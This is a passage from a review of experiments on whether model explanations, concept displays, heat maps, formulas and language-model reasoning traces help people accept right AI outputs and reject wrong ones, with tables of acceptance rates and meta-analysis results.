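When participants could see that the two assessments agreed, they accepted more of the model's outputs, both correct and incorrect. Seeing a disagreement had almost no effect on their behavior. Across all listings, showing the assessments raised acceptance of correct outputs from 69.8 to 74.7 percent and of incorrect outputs from 58.1 to 64.2 percent. Participants' ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, measured as d′, stayed at about 0.3.

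Human task accuracy still rose by about 2 points because the model was right more often than it was wrong, but the increase fell just short of statistical significance. If the model had been right only 30 percent of the time, the same changes in acceptance would have lowered accuracy by almost 3 points. Even the most accurate group, which saw all three assessments with explanations, got 66.9 percent right, less than the 75 percent its members would have got by accepting every combined assessment.

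With explanations, acceptance of correct outputs rose from 69.9 to 74.6 percent, and acceptance of incorrect outputs rose from 60.0 to 62.3 percent. The rise for incorrect outputs could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two rises. Mishra and colleagues therefore do not treat this as evidence that explanations helped people tell right outputs from wrong ones, even though accuracy rose by about 3 points.

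The researchers had expected visible disagreement to make people more cautious, and they offer several reasons why it didn't. The interface didn't tell participants what a disagreement meant. The photo-based assessment usually judged the price reasonable, so people may not have taken it seriously when it disagreed. Each explanation participants saw covered only its own source, so none addressed why the two assessments differed.

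Accepting an output because two assessments agree can be reasonable, since agreement is a sign of accuracy in many real systems. Participants received no feedback that could have shown them that it wasn't in this study. But both assessments came from the same model and could share its mistakes, so they were weaker evidence than two independent opinions. By Jacovi and colleagues' definition, the added trust was unwarranted because the outputs that participants trusted more were no more accurate than the others.

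### Judgements that users can check

Users can check the email concepts more easily than the car assessments. If the display wrongly indicates that an email sets no deadline, a user can spot the mistake by reading the email, which gives her a reason to doubt the model's answer. A car buyer who reads that the photographs suggest a reasonable price can check this only by judging the price herself, which is the task she wanted help with. This may be why the concepts helped people reject wrong answers about emails, while the additional assessments led them to accept more wrong answers about cars.

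The sparrow experiment complicates this explanation, because chest stripes are at least as easy to check as the tone of an email. One possible reason is that the sparrow model's concepts were unreliable even when its answer was right, so a wrong concept was a weaker sign of a wrong answer than in the email experiment. In tests on this pair of species, 60 percent of the features the model detected were present according to the dataset's labels, compared with 87 percent for the email model.

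Seeing wrong intermediate judgements could lead people to reject a correct answer. In an exploratory analysis of photographs that the sparrow model classified correctly, people who could only read the concepts seemed less likely to accept its answer when more of the concepts were wrong. People who could edit the concepts showed no such tendency. The difference between the two groups was barely significant, but it suggests that controls could help users learn when a mistake doesn't matter, because they can correct a wrong concept and see that the answer stays the same.

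The boxes also didn't show how strongly the model had detected each concept, although its answer depended on this. Two photographs could therefore produce identical boxes but different answers, and a person could find all six boxes correct even when the answer was wrong.

These experiments had many more participants than model errors. Bogani and colleagues used six misclassified emails and four misclassified sparrows, and each participant saw two. Mishra and colleagues used 16 car listings that the model got wrong, and each participant saw four. A result may therefore depend on the oddities of a particular email or car. In the car experiment, people rejected wrong outputs somewhat more often when the two assessments disagreed, even when the disagreement was hidden from them, so those listings may have looked more suspicious.

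The tasks were also simpler than much real work. Bogani and colleagues removed sender addresses from the emails so that people couldn't rely on evidence outside the model's concepts. With an ordinary inbox, people would have had other ways to catch a wrong answer, so the concepts might have helped less.

People's familiarity with a task may also matter. Furby and colleagues suggest that the dermatologists treated the model as a second opinion, while blackjack players may have followed it when they were unsure. In the car experiment, people who knew more about used-car prices rejected more of the model's wrong outputs. None of these experiments compared experts who saw intermediate judgements with experts who saw only the answer.

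## Do explanations help people tell an accurate classifier from an inaccurate one?

Most classifiers do not compute their answers from concepts that people can name. To explain one of these models, researchers usually highlight parts of the input or, if the model is simple enough, show its formula. Three experiments from 2018 to 2020 tested whether these explanations help people judge a model. The models were primitive by today's standards, but the experiments are still useful because they varied the model or its explanation while keeping the task the same.

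### Highlights on good and bad classifiers

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked people to decide whether tweets were offensive. Participants first labelled 15 tweets on their own. They then labelled 15 "very similar" tweets, which were actually the same ones, with a classifier's prediction beside each. One classifier labelled 97 percent of tweets correctly, another 76 percent, and a third only 3 percent because the researchers had trained it on reversed labels.

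Some participants saw only the verdict. Others also saw four highlighted words, either the ones that had influenced the verdict most or ones chosen at random. To check that the highlights of influential words were faithful, the researchers gave each classifier the highlighted words alone. The classifiers reached their original verdicts at least 97 percent of the time with the influential words and about three quarters of the time with the random ones.

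After the task, participants filled in a 19-item trust questionnaire. The table gives the average scores of the nine groups, which had about 32 people each.

| Classifier's accuracy | No highlights | Faithful highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the highlights did. Faithful highlights didn't help people tell the classifiers apart, though they also didn't lead people to trust the worst one. The gap in trust between the best and worst classifiers was 1.0 without highlights and 0.8 with faithful ones. Between the classifiers with 97 and 76 percent accuracy, a more realistic choice for a company, the gap was 0.4 without highlights and 0.1 with faithful ones. The groups were too small to establish that highlights narrowed the gap, but there is no sign that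 they widened it.

Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect a classifier to have human-like reasons. A classifier that relies on statistical associations may highlight words that seem odd to readers, and so lose some of their trust even when its classification is correct.

Participants' behavior differed from the trust they reported. Papenmeier and colleagues counted how often participants abandoned a correct label for the classifier's wrong one. With the 97 percent accurate classifier, participants did so at 36 percent of opportunities when they saw faithful highlights, 17 percent when they saw random highlights and 6 percent when they saw none. The group that saw no highlights reported the most trust but was misled least often. This evidence is weak because such an accurate classifier gave each person only about one opportunity, and the researchers describe the measure as ambiguous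 and highly variable.

Participants had also just labelled the same tweets themselves, so they could see most of the classifier's errors without any explanation by comparing its labels with their own. Highlights might matter more in a task where users can't judge the answers, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Faulty highlights on a decent model

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, kept the model the same and varied the explanation. They asked 1,058 people to guess ages from photographs of faces. Some participants saw the model's guess, and some also saw a heat map of the pixels that had supposedly influenced it.

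The researchers used three kinds of map. The genuine ones mostly marked the eyes, lines on the face and the area around the mouth. The second kind came from another model, which the researchers had trained on photographs whose background brightness revealed the person's age. These maps therefore often marked the background. The third kind showed random blobs near the edge of the photograph.

In the table, a guess is "close" if its error was less than 8.65 years, the average for all human and model guesses, and "far off" otherwise. The last two columns compare participants' errors with those of people who worked without the model.

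| What participants saw | Average error | Person far off, model close | Person close, model far off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 10.0 years | – | – |
| Model's guess | 8.4 years | 2.3 years smaller | 1.1 years larger |
| Guess and genuine map | 8.0 years | 3.2 years smaller | 1.1 years larger |
| Guess and map from the other model | 8.5 years | 2.5 years smaller | 1.2 years larger |
| Guess and random map | 8.7 years | 2.8 years smaller | 0.8 years larger |

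The model's guess helped people overall but hurt them in cases where their guess was close and the model's was far off. The maps made no statistically significant difference to either effect. The last two columns are only a rough guide because they sort cases by participants' final guesses, which the display may already have influenced. But Chu and colleagues also measured how far people's guesses were from the model's, and none of the maps changed that distance significantly, whether the model was close or far off.

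People who ignored a faulty map were no worse off here, because the model was as accurate as ever, but they had no way of knowing that. A map centred on the wall behind someone's head is a reason to suspect that the model can't judge faces. If people use the model just as much after seeing such a map, a similar map is unlikely to protect them from an inaccurate model.

Participants rated how understandable and reasonable the maps were on a seven-point scale, giving the genuine maps 5.4 and the random ones 4.7. One participant noticed that the model was poor at recognising faces, but wrote that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". This person judged the model by its answers and ignored the explanation, much as the people labelling tweets may have done.

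In the *Don't be Fooled* (2024) experiment, incorrect explanations made people perform worse both while working with an AI and later, when they did the task alone. A study that measured performance only while people had the AI's help would miss the later effect.

### A price formula in full view

A heat map is vague, so people may ignore it because they can't tell what it means. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested a display that showed a model's entire formula. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The simplest version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed starting amount. Another version used eight features. Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only the prices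 it produced.

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments, learning the real price of each, and then priced twelve more. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's prices, so they had understood it. Yet they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's prices. Following it more closely would have helped them, since the model was more accurate than its users on ordinary apartments.

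The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high, because the bathrooms alone added $1,050,000. Anyone who read the formula could have worked this out, but people who saw the formula corrected the price less than people who didn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment themselves before they learned there was a model. This time, people who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes as well as everyone else did. In the fourth, some participants saw a red message about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula again made people worse at correcting the price if they didn't see the message, but it made no detectable difference if they did.

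Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula overloaded people with information, so they overlooked what was strange about the apartment. The last two experiments fit this explanation, because pricing an apartment without help and reading a warning about it both draw attention to the apartment. Participants in the first two experiments may also have stuck to their guess of the model's price, which they had to make before giving their own. Those who knew the formula guessed higher. The fourth experiment dropped the guess and the formula still did harm, so this can't be the whole explanation.

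The flaw was also hard to spot in the formula. Its numbers work for ordinary apartments, but it has no adjustment for having more bathrooms than bedrooms, so a reader has to notice that something is missing. In the phishing experiment described earlier, people only had to notice that a displayed concept didn't match the email, and the display did help them reject wrong answers.

These experiments tested only a few strange apartments, most of which the researchers had invented. They establish that showing people the full model can make it harder for them to catch a large mistake, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

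### Following right and wrong advice

*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept inaccurate recommendations, including *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021).

Hunsicker and colleagues had 218 people rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants read each applicant's CV and saw an algorithm's suitability score, from 0 to 100 percent. Three scores were accurate and three were 40 percent too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five qualifications had raised or lowered each score.

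The charts for the inaccurate scores contained evidence of the errors. One chart showed English skills counting against an applicant whose CV described her as fluent. The researchers expected people to notice such contradictions and move further from the score.

People noticed that something was wrong with the inaccurate scores. Their own ratings differed from the inaccurate scores by 27 points on average, compared with 15 points for the accurate scores. But people who saw charts gave ratings closer to the inaccurate scores than people who didn't, while the charts made no detectable difference for the accurate scores. The charts also made people feel that they understood the algorithm better, though their trust ratings hardly changed. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that an explanation is reassuring whatever it contains.

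This result came from an exploratory analysis, and the errors were unusually large and all in the same direction. It is still evidence against the idea that users will catch a model's mistakes whenever they can check its reasoning, because the CV was on the same page as the chart and users could have compared the two.

One possible reason is that people don't read explanations closely. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found this by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, where they asked people to predict which university students would drop out. To test participants' attention, they hid a line in one explanation telling them to choose the wrong answer, and 87 percent of those who passed an ordinary attention check missed it.

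The hidden instruction was in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. Across the study, people spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. They seem to have read explanations mainly when the AI surprised them. If so, an explanation is unlikely to help users notice when they and the AI have made the same error.

The analysis covered 283 people, each of whom judged 15 students before and after seeing the AI's prediction. The AI predicted 11 of the 15 correctly. When it disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48 percent of the time if it was right and 34 percent of the time if it was wrong. The calculation introduced earlier gives a d′ of about 0.36, close to the 0.3 in the used-car experiment. These figures include people who saw no explanation, so they measure how well people judged the AI's advice in general.

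Spillner and colleagues also report the figures by type of explanation. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read a written explanation switched 77 percent of the time when the AI was right and 73 percent when it was wrong, so they followed it often but could barely tell when they should. People with AI experience who read the written explanation switched 51 percent of the time when the AI was right and 37 percent when it was wrong. Experienced people who saw the explanation as a bar chart switched slightly more often when the AI was wrong (59 percent) than when it was right (53 percent).

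These comparisons are only suggestive, because the researchers did not test them statistically. Also, the people who saw text or charts took part in a later round, with a different model from the one used for the highlights.

Explanations can reduce overreliance in some conditions. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people followed an AI's wrong predictions less often when its explanations were simpler than the task, or when a correct answer earned them more money. Both results make sense if people check an explanation only when that takes little effort or pays well. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also reports that the best form of AI support depended strongly on the task.

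### What explanations add on average

The newest meta-analysis of how explanations affect accuracy, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), pools 33 studies of classification tasks. People given an AI's predictions and explanations were 0.52 standard deviations more accurate than people working alone, and 0.09 standard deviations more accurate than people given only the predictions (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

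That effect is small. If accuracy follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen person who saw explanations will be more accurate than a randomly chosen person who saw only predictions about 52.5 percent of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50 percent.

Even this may be an overestimate. Explanations added 0.28 standard deviations in the studies with the highest risk of bias, but 0.05 in those with a low risk, which chance could easily explain. Displays of which inputs mattered, such as highlights, added 0.11 on average, but Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation. An earlier meta-analysis of only nine articles, by Schemmer and colleagues (2022), also found a small gain that was not statistically significant.

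Haag could not test whether the effect depends on the model's accuracy, because too few studies reported that accuracy or varied it enough. This is a serious gap because, when a model is usually right, persuading users to follow it is enough to make them more accurate. It is therefore unclear how much of the average gain comes from better judgement.

Explanations are more clearly linked to trust. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. This correlation doesn't show whether people placed the extra trust in the more accurate systems.

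In another meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 74 studies and found that people using an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Whether the AI gave explanations did not account for the differences between studies.

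### Learning from a model's errors

People can learn how accurate a model is by using it. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people decided with an AI's help whether two photographs showed the same person. In Carragher and Hancock (2023), people relied more on a more accurate system without being told how accurate it was. In Fysh and Bindemann (2018), participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, and they came to rely more on the AI when its advice was repeatedly correct.

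An invented example shows how quickly a person can judge a model's accuracy from its errors. A birdwatcher knows that her program is right either 90 percent or 70 percent of the time, and she considers both equally likely. She learns the true species after each photograph, counts the program's errors, and chooses whichever accuracy makes that count more likely. Her chance of choosing correctly is 71 percent after five photographs, 79 percent after ten, and 88 percent after 20.

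To judge a bird-identification program's accuracy from highlights alone, a user would need to know which parts of a bird a good program relies on, whether the highlights show what this program actually used, and how often a program that relies on the right parts identifies the bird correctly. She could measure its accuracy from its errors without knowing any of this.

But judging accuracy by counting errors takes a long time when errors are rare. To have the same 88 percent chance of correctly telling a 99 percent accurate program from a 97 percent accurate one, she would need about 250 photographs. She would also have to find out the true answers. The people labelling tweets could use their own labels as a substitute, but someone who asks a chatbot a legal question may never learn whether the answer was right.

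Explanations may be more useful to people who get outcome feedback, meaning they are told the right answer after each case. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues collected. Only ten included outcome feedback. The typical study had 30 cases, no practice and no outcome feedback, so participants had little opportunity to learn when the AI was wrong.

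In studies where people saw explanations but got no outcome feedback, the person and AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. In studies where people had both explanations and feedback, the pair performed 0.3 standard deviations better, although the uncertainty interval includes zero. In studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Feedback could help people learn what an explanation looks like when the AI is wrong, which they can't learn from explanations alone.

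None of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the difference could come from the kinds of task in which researchers chose to provide feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues call for experiments that would settle the question.

People also learn from experience only about the kinds of case they have met. In the first apartment experiment, participants learned the real prices of ten ordinary apartments before the test. They could tell from these that the model was useful, but not that it would misprice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. An explanation would be most valuable in a case like that, where the user has no past errors to learn from, but seeing the formula made participants less likely to correct the mistake.

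## Do the reasoning traces of language models help users catch wrong answers?

A reasoning trace looks easier to check than a heat map or a price formula because it is ordinary text, laid out step by step. A user could in principle follow it and find the step that went wrong. Researchers have tested whether people do this by comparing those who see the reasoning with those who see only the answer, or by planting errors in the reasoning and counting how many readers notice.

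### Problems that users can't solve themselves

Palod and colleagues wanted participants who could follow an explanation but couldn't check the answer on their own, since people who can check an answer don't need the explanation. They showed about 125 high-school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, by DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model.

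The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups of about 25. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace, written by another model in under 250 words. A fourth saw an argument for the answer, written afterward by a model told to explain why the answer was correct. The last group saw arguments both for and against the answer.

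In the table, "judged correctly" is the share of answers that people rightly accepted or rejected. False trust is, as before, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and d′ (discrimination) is calculated from the first two columns.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged correctly | False trust | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
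| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% | 0.54 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the trace accepted many more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, but no more of the wrong ones. These results don't fit the paper's conclusion that traces, like one-sided arguments, are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. If the trace had only made people readier to accept answers, acceptance would have risen to about 70 percent for wrong answers as well as to 75 percent for right ones.

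In this experiment, the trace helped people recognise right answers but didn't help them catch wrong ones. It seems to have made people both more willing to accept answers and better at judging them. Both changes raise acceptance of right answers. For wrong answers, greater willingness raises acceptance and better judgement lowers it, and here the two effects cancelled out.

Even this is uncertain, because each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgments. The trace's true effect on acceptance of wrong answers could plausibly be anything from a 14-point fall to a 14-point rise. The trace affected acceptance of right and wrong answers differently, but if every judgment were independent, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 13 percent of the time. The experiment is too small to establish that traces help users tell right answers from wrong ones, but it gives little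 support to the claim that traces only make users more likely to accept an answer, whether right or wrong.

### How the comparison decides the verdict

These results can make traces look helpful, useless or harmful, depending on the measure and on the group that serves as the baseline.

The trace's apparent effect depends on the measure. People who saw the trace accepted 64.5 percent of all answers, compared with 57.3 percent for people who saw only the answer. Half the answers were wrong, so both groups accepted too many, and by this measure the trace seems to have made matters worse. The trace made no difference when only wrong answers are considered, but it helped when the measure is false trust.

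False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation, although Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased it compared with showing no explanation. They acknowledge the result in a footnote and suggest that participants in that group knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones. But they had recruited all five groups for their limited knowledge, so this doesn't justify disregarding the no-explanation group.

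The main statistical analysis compares each group with the people who saw arguments for and against the answer. People who saw the trace accepted a larger share of both wrong answers (54.0 percent, compared with 46.9) and right ones (75.0 percent, compared with 67.7). Chance could explain either difference, and overall the two groups judged answers equally well. The analysis doesn't compare showing the trace with showing the answer alone, which is the comparison a company needs to decide whether to show the trace.

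People who saw the traces still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The traces protected users less than one might have hoped, even if seeing them did no harm.

### Arguments for and against the answer

Palod and colleagues compare the two-sided display to peer review, in which an editor weighs a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Participants who saw the two-sided display accepted the fewest wrong answers. The difference was clearest against the one-sided argument, which made the odds of accepting a wrong answer 1.7 times as high.

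The evidence that two-sided arguments are better than no explanation is weaker. People who saw these arguments judged 7.3 percentage points more answers correctly than people who saw only the answer. The gain was statistically significant in the researchers' regression model, but their simpler comparison of the two percentages gives a range from a 2.6-point loss to a 17-point gain.

They also write that only people who saw this display accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the answer-only group. But people who saw the summary also did both, by smaller margins. They accepted 5.6 points more of the right answers and 3.2 points fewer of the wrong ones, though chance could easily produce these differences.

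One example suggests how the two-sided display might work. For a calculus problem that R1 had solved correctly, the case against the answer listed possible slips, such as dropping a factor of one half, but identified none in the solution. A reader who noticed that the objections were all hypothetical would have a reason to accept the answer. When an answer is wrong, the case against it may name the actual mistake. The experiment didn't test whether readers used the arguments this way.

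Whether a company should show the trace or the two-sided arguments depends on how often its model is right. The acceptance rates in the table imply that with a 90 percent accurate model, people would correctly accept or reject 72 percent of answers if they saw the trace and 66 percent if they saw both arguments. With a 30 percent accurate model, the figures would be 55 and 57 percent. These are rough estimates, since the acceptance rates were measured with a model that was right half the time.

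### Familiarity with the problem

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. Those who said they immediately knew the answer also had to give it. The table shows the share of answers that participants judged correctly.

| What participants saw | Knew the answer | Might solve it with more time | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
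| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who didn't know the answer and saw no explanation did slightly worse than chance. With the trace, they did 12 to 14 points better. When people said they knew the answer, they judged 80 percent of answers correctly without any explanation, and none of the displays improved on that. This fits the tweet experiment, where highlights didn't help people who had already labelled the tweets themselves.

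The trace and the two-sided arguments may have confused people who already knew the answer, since those shown either one scored more than 16 points lower than those shown only the answer. But this column is based on few judgments, because the researchers had chosen problems that most participants couldn't solve. Participants also chose their own category, and some who said they knew the answer were surely mistaken.

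Palod and colleagues write that the two-sided arguments help most when users aren't confident that they can solve a problem. Their results support this for people who thought they might solve it with more time. Among people who couldn't solve it at all, 58.9 percent of judgments were correct with the trace and 56.7 percent with the two-sided arguments, and the false trust rates were 43.9 and 45.9 percent respectively. The trace's slight advantage is too small to favour either display.

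### Which flaws readers notice

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice flaws in the reasoning itself in *Critical or Compliant?*. They showed each of 800 American crowd workers a picture, a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally wrong. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

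The researchers started with reasoning that two people had checked for errors. To create a flawed version, they picked a sentence that was important to the verdict and made one of three changes. For an omission, they deleted the sentence and edited the text to hide the gap. For a contradiction, they rewrote the sentence to deny its main claim, so that it clashed with other steps. For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that wasn't in the picture or the description.

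They also varied the verdict, so that half of the items had the human annotators' verdict from the original dataset and half had the opposite one. The table lists these verdicts as right and wrong, although moral questions don't have an answer key as exam problems do. "High reliance" means a rating of at least 5 out of 7 for agreement or trust.

| Reasoning | Reported an error, all items | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | Missed the error and relied highly |
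|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4% | 27% | – |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% | 14.5% |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 51% | 78% | 13.0% |

Participants read the reasoning critically to some extent, since they reported errors far more often when the reasoning contained them. They were much worse at noticing omissions. Readers can see a contradiction or an invented detail on the page, but they have to know what should be there to notice that something is missing. The flaw in the apartment-price formula was hard to spot for the same reason.

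Park and colleagues suggest another reason. People routinely leave obvious steps out of an argument, so readers may have filled in the missing steps themselves and seen nothing wrong. In that case, some of the "missed" omissions were harmless abbreviations.

Omissions were also about twice as likely as other flaws to go unnoticed by someone who then relied heavily on the model, almost entirely because readers missed more of them. Among people who missed a flaw, the share who relied heavily on the model was 45 percent for omissions, 47 percent for contradictions and 39 percent for hallucinations. The exact rate for omissions is uncertain because an appendix gives 42 percent for right verdicts and 35 percent for wrong ones, which can't average to 27.5 percent. Omissions have the highest rate in both sets of figures.

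The weakness matters because models often leave steps out. When Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 look for errors in the unaltered reasoning of six models, omissions were the most common kind. A model acting as checker also missed most of the planted omissions, finding only 31 percent when given the same general question as the participants. When the researchers gave it definitions of the three kinds of error, it found 79 percent, with no increase in false alarms. People might also find more omissions if told to look for missing steps, but the experiment didn't test this.

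### Judging the reasoning by the answer

Participants in the moral experiment reported more errors when the verdict was wrong, by 23 points when the reasoning was sound and by 17 to 27 points when it was flawed. A verdict they disliked therefore seems to have made people more likely to report an error but no better at finding one.

Readers' reports of faults in sound reasoning may not all have been mistakes. An argument can have no contradictions, invented claims or gaps and still reach a bad verdict because it starts from a bad moral premise. A reader who objects to that premise has found a real fault, although the researchers' categories don't include it.

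Park and colleagues found that people who missed a planted error agreed with the verdict more than people who noticed it (4.08 compared with 3.30 out of 7) and trusted the system more (3.12 compared with 1.99). They interpret this as evidence that people's reliance doesn't change when they miss an error. But people missed more errors when the verdict was right, and they also agreed more with right verdicts. Based on the averages in the paper, whether the verdict was right would by itself account for roughly nine-tenths of the difference in agreement and half of the difference in trust. So noticing an error probably lowered people's trust in the system, but it may have had little effect on how much they agreed with the verdict.

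People may be right to keep an answer after they find a flaw in the reasoning. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 68 people check simple facts with a chatbot. Each person asked six questions the researchers supplied and saw a yes-or-no answer with a step-by-step rationale. The researchers planted a factual or logical error in half of the rationales. People accepted the answer 94 percent of the time when the rationale was correct and 86 percent when it was incorrect. Their trust in the information fell from 4.09 to 3.81 out of 5.

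The paper's example shows why it would be a mistake to read the 86 percent as overreliance. The question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the chatbot correctly answers no. In the incorrect rationale, the chatbot places Miami in California, then says the city is on the Atlantic and concludes that it is not on the West Coast. Anyone who knows where Miami is should accept the answer despite the error. If the other items had the same form, people who rejected the answer because of a flawed rationale were making a mistake.

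The experiment by Sun and colleagues therefore measures how people react to bad reasoning, not whether reasoning helps them catch wrong answers. Several participants wrote that a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer made them wary, even if the answer seemed right. This is a sensible reaction if the same chatbot will later answer questions they know nothing about.

Sun and colleagues also write that incorrect rationales reduced trust more than showing no rationale did. Their experiment had no group without rationales, so it can't support this claim. One group had to click a button to see the rationale, another saw it after a short delay, and the rest saw it at once. Acceptance ranged from 88 to 95 percent across the groups. The differences weren't significant, but each group had only 22 or 23 people.

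### Confident wording

Both experiments with planted errors also varied how confident the reasoning sounded, independently of whether it was correct. Park and colleagues changed individual words, so a step might begin with "it is evident that" or include "possibly". Participants reported an error in 50.4 percent of items with hedged wording, 47.0 percent with neutral wording and 40.5 percent with confident wording. These averages appear to include items with sound reasoning, so part of the drop may be due to fewer false alarms. Confident wording had no detectable effect on agreement or trust.

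Sun and colleagues added a sentence to the end of the rationale in which the chatbot described itself as very certain or somewhat hesitant. People accepted 96 percent of answers after a statement of certainty, 91 percent with no statement and 84 percent after a statement of hesitation. The 12-point gap between certainty and hesitation is larger than the 8-point gap between correct and incorrect rationales. People also trusted the chatbot more when it expressed more certainty.

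The experiments may have reached different results on trust because they presented confidence differently. An explicit statement of certainty is easier to notice than a few changed adverbs. Participants in the fact-checking experiment also saw all three versions in a row, which made the contrast obvious, while each participant in the moral experiment saw only one. People may also be less willing to defer to a confident-sounding model on a moral question than on a factual one.

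In both experiments, the confident wording was unrelated to whether the reasoning was correct, so people who accepted more answers because of it were responding to style. Confidence that tracks accuracy could be useful, but neither experiment tested it.

### The formats people prefer

If users could tell which displays help them, companies could simply ask. Lim and colleagues tested this with 50 people, recruited in university classes, who saw GPT-5's reasoning in six formats. The formats came from six ways of prompting the model:

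- a direct answer, with no request to reason
- one chain of steps
- several separate chains with a majority vote
- a plan followed by its execution
- a series of smaller questions
- a general template applied to the problem

The problems covered school arithmetic, factual questions and logic puzzles.

For one problem, participants had to say which step, if any, contained an error. Some versions had one planted error and the rest had none. In the table, "located" is how often people who chose a step in a flawed version chose the right one. A false alarm is any response other than "no error" to a correct version. At the end, participants picked the most helpful format, though five saw no difference.

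| Format | Picked as most helpful | Errors located | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 |
| Chain of steps | 11 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 |
| Several chains and a vote | 0 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 |
| Plan and execution | 13 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 |
| Smaller questions | 11 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 |
| Template | 7 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats, although a plain chain of steps is better for checking. The best example is the plan format, which got the most votes even though people using it often blamed the wrong step. A mistake in a plan may carry over into the execution, so the reader sees an error in both places.

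The general conclusion is stronger than the data support. The plan beat the plain chain by two votes. The smaller questions got as many votes as the plain chain, and people located errors in them almost as well. False alarms differed by only a few responses, with two for the plain chain and five each for the plan and the smaller questions. The researchers also describe participants as unwilling to verify the formats they trusted, but the plan averaged 2.64 on a scale from 1 ("would definitely verify") to 5 ("would not verify"), which is closer to "not sure" than to unwilling.

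People could also find an error without understanding it. When they located the right step, they named the right kind of error in only 43 of 109 cases. Structure also didn't help them see which steps mattered. Agreement about the most important step was 0.37 with several chains, 0.30 with the plain chain and 0.11 with the template, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

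The exam experiment is better evidence that people misjudge how much reasoning helps them. After each answer, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached the answer. Participants said yes for 83.0 percent of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5 percent of the traces, even though the traces came from the model that solved the problem and a second model wrote the arguments afterwards.

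People accepted 87 percent of answers when they called the trace helpful and 36 percent when they didn't. Yet the paper's figures imply that 55 percent of the answers whose traces people called helpful were right, compared with 44 percent of the others. People relied heavily on whether a trace seemed helpful, even though this was a weak sign of a right answer. But some of them may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to accept the answer.

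### Why the detection rates differ

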